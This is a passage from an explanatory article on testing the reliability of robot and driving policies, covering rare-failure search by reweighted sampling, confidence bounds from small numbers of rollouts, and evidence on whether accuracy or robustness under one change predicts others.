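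The conditions are hard to meet for an imitation policy. When Pomerleau shifted ALVINN's road images, the right steering changed too, which breaks the first condition. Kalra and colleagues' pixel patterns do not change the right action, but nobody can show that the altered images are as probable as the originals. The method even excludes some image sets used for classification, such as CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred and so a shifted picture would be unusual.

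### Searching for failures that almost never happen

Reweighting is most useful when failures are rare, because showing by random testing that a failure rate is below $\varepsilon$ takes at least $1/\varepsilon$ trials. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to test-drive at least 100 million miles, and for 95% confidence it would need about 300 million without a crash.

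The experiments used two kinds of simulated agent, both trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. One controls a humanoid body that has to stay standing, and the other drives round a track. Each episode starts from a random posture or on a random track. One typical humanoid agent fell in about one episode in 110,000. A random test would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent's whole training took.

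A program cannot learn to predict failures from so few examples. The team therefore trained the predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed much more often. To find a failure, the search draws many ordinary starting conditions and runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, it samples risky starting conditions more often than safe ones and reweights the results. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, over five agents, and the number needed for the estimated failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

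| Task | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimate the rate, guided sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure took 198 times less testing for driving and 3,100 times less for the humanoid (again medians). Estimating the failure rate took only 14 and 34 times less. A search for one failure can stop as soon as it finds one, whereas an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs.

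Uesato and colleagues also prove that the best sampling distribution is proportional to $U(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from starting condition $x$. In the glare example, this puts about 7% of test drives in glare. With 1,000 drives, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.33 percentage points under this allocation, 0.38 under ordinary random testing and 0.44 under the half-and-half test. The half-and-half test is worse than random testing because two thirds of the failures occur without glare, but only half of its drives are without glare.

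The half-and-half test does better if nearly all the risk lies in the rare condition. If the policy failed in only 0.01% of drives without glare, the test would be as precise as an ordinary one with about 19 times as many drives. A tester therefore needs a rough idea of where the failures are before deciding what share of drives to run in the rare condition.

Guided sampling also found differences in reliability that random testing missed. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, even after 500,000 episodes in total, so it gave no reason to prefer one of those 36 over another. The guided method selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

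These experiments drew every starting condition from the agents' training distribution, so each failure could really happen in the simulator. A search that invents inputs lacks this advantage. The method also assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how earlier versions failed. If the agent has a new weakness in conditions that the predictor rates as safe, the search will rarely sample those conditions and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low.

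Later work, such as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), limits this last risk by mixing in some samples from the ordinary distribution. If one test in ten comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10, so an unexpected failure raises the estimate moderately instead of making it jump.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied weighted evaluation to an imitation policy on a real arm. The policy, a version of π0.5, had to pick up a banana and put it down elsewhere. They used a risk predictor to help choose new demonstrations, and the finished system switched to a specially trained policy in scenes that looked risky. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%. It was 8.53% for a system with the same switch but with extra demonstrations from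 randomly chosen scenes.

These estimates rest on 50 weighted trials, and the weights were very uneven. The usual measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

which equals the number of trials if all the weights $w_i$ are the same. Here it was 12.44. In a test of 12 equally weighted trials, a single failure moves the rate by about 8 points, more than the 4.81 points between the two systems. He, Tian and colleagues describe the estimates as imprecise. They also point out that reweighting cannot supply scenes that the collection never selected.

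### What a few rollouts support

Most tests of real robots use neither weights nor thousands of trials. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would succeed in 20 rollouts out of 20 about 5% of the time, so 20 successes in 20 rollouts show only that the success rate is at least 86%, at 95% confidence. For $n$ successes in $n$ rollouts, the lower bound is $0.05^{1/n}$. Reaching a bound of 95% takes 59 rollouts without a failure, 99% takes 299, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

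Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, derive the tightest possible bounds of this kind. The standard calculation is slightly too cautious because successes come in whole numbers. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count makes the confidence exactly 95% and the bound tighter on average, but two testers with identical results can then report different bounds. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the randomised bound is never below 86%.

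They applied it to a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. With a second red object in view, the policy succeeded in 4 of 50 rollouts, which gives a lower bound of 3.5% on its success rate. When the other objects in view were not red, it succeeded in 38 of 50 (76%), with a lower bound of 64.1%. An engineer who requires a 60% success rate could accept the second setting but not the first.

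The effects of colour changes in Vincent and colleagues' simulated tests were hard to predict. Performance fell sharply on the Can task when the can was lime green and the floor beige, and on Square when the nut was tan, but it hardly fell on Lift when the cube was blue. In simulation, they could also check the bounds against 1,000 rollouts of each policy. They calculated 100 bounds for each of five tasks, using 40 rollouts for each bound, and between 90 and 97 of the 100 were correct, depending on the task.

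The guarantee requires independent rollouts under constant conditions. It no longer holds if the light changes during testing, or if the tester continues until the results look good. The tester should fix the number of rollouts and the method of choosing starting positions beforehand. In simulation, *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) also fixes 400 combinations of task and altered configuration in advance and runs every policy on the same ones, so a policy cannot look better because it was tested on easier scenes.

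The bound holds only for the conditions that the rollouts sampled. Twenty successes in bright light give no information about dim light, so the tester has to assume that the policy always fails there. If dim light makes up at most 1% of use and the rest resembles the test, the lower bound on overall success is still 85%, but if dim light makes up 30%, the bound drops to 60%.

### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

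Testing every condition separately takes a lot of work, so it would help if the score on one kind of change predicted the score on others. The best evidence on whether it does comes from image classifiers, because researchers can compare hundreds of them.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested over 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on changed data, using a scale that stretches the values near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. Accuracy on familiar images explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 99.0% on images with artificial fog, and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years.

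Their theory explains when to expect this. Two classes form two round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. The change multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, then shifts their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with $\Phi^{-1}$ again the inverse of the normal distribution function,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on changed data})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data})$$

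With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar data drops to 87.5%, and one with 99% accuracy drops to 94.8%. The error in this approximation shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, because a random direction in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. In 10,000 dimensions, only about a hundredth of the shift typically acts on the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can point the whole shift in that direction, and the relationship between the two accuracies can then fail. This is a good reason to treat adversarial scores and scores under ordinary changes as different measurements.

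Even under ordinary changes, accuracy on new data does not always rise in line with accuracy on familiar data. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. When random pixel noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the original images explained only 44% of the variation in accuracy on the noisy ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when training data is mislabelled and has many irrelevant features, models that do better on familiar data can even do worse on changed data. Robot demonstrations contain operators' mistakes and irrelevant cues such as camera angles, so the same reversal is at least possible for policies trained on them.

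A different measure is how much better a model does on changed data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this effective robustness. They computed it for models from a collection of 204 ImageNet classifiers, tested under 213 conditions. They also checked whether models that resist artificial changes do unexpectedly well on newly collected photographs. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations.

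Models trained to resist adversarial changes were the one exception. They were more consistent between neighbouring video frames than predicted, by 6.7 percentage points on one test and 4.9 on another. But this training lowered their general accuracy so much that they usually did worse on the videos than ordinary models. Training on far more varied data was the only method that helped across several natural changes, and the gains were small.

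The two studies are compatible. A better classifier tends to do better on all kinds of test data, but extra resistance to one artificial change is poor evidence of extra resistance to a natural one.

For robots, the evidence is newer and comes mostly from simulation. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the rollout and 20 made during it. In the paper's printed success rates, policies that did better on the unchanged tasks generally did better on the changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.77 for changes made before the rollout and 0.93 for changes made during it. The paper nevertheless stresses that success without changes does not reliably predict robustness. It gives the example of FastWAM, which beat π0.5 on the unchanged tasks (97.8% against 93.3%) but lost to it when changes came during the rollout (70.1% against 73.8%).

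Part of this comes from a few weak policies that did badly at everything. Among the 12 policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time without changes, the correlations fall to 0.45 and 0.83. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared six policies whose average scores on standard LIBERO all lay between 96.5% and 98.1%. Across these six, the rank correlation between success on standard LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus was −0.37, and the correlation between success on LIBERO-Plus and on reworded instructions was 0.09. With six policies, neither value differs reliably from zero. Standard LIBERO can still separate poor policies from good ones, but it is of little use for choosing among the best. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), for example, AVA-VLA succeeded slightly more often than CogACT without changes (95% against 94%) but less often with them (50% against 58%).

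Averaging over many kinds of change also hides the fact that success under one kind can be almost unrelated to success under another. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* results for changes made beforehand, policies that did well with altered surroundings also tended to do well with an altered robot state (rank correlation 0.77). Success under altered camera images was almost unrelated to either (correlations 0.03 and −0.14). FastWAM, for example, succeeded in 87.5% of rollouts with an altered robot state but in 5.2% with altered camera images.

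The same change can affect a policy differently depending on when it happens. LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the start and 60.8% when it changed partway through. Moving the place where the arm had to put the object had the opposite pattern, with 56.7% success when it moved before the start and 29.2% when it moved partway through.

Rewording an instruction may barely affect a policy's success because the policy hardly uses the instruction, as with the models that kept fetching their usual object in LIBERO. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), rewording lowered average success on single-arm tasks by 0.28% for ACT and 19.16% for π0.5. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores the instruction.

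Correlations across policies cannot show what happens when engineers deliberately improve one kind of robustness. *LIBERO-RIG* comes closer by comparing the original OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues retrained on altered scenes. Retraining raised success from 70.1% to 86.7% with a turned camera and from 59.0% to 78.7% with a moved camera. It made almost no difference on faults that leave the camera image unchanged. For example, when the arm carried out every command in a slightly rotated direction, as happens if its calibration with the camera is off, the retrained model succeeded in 66.3% of rollouts and the original in 67.3%.
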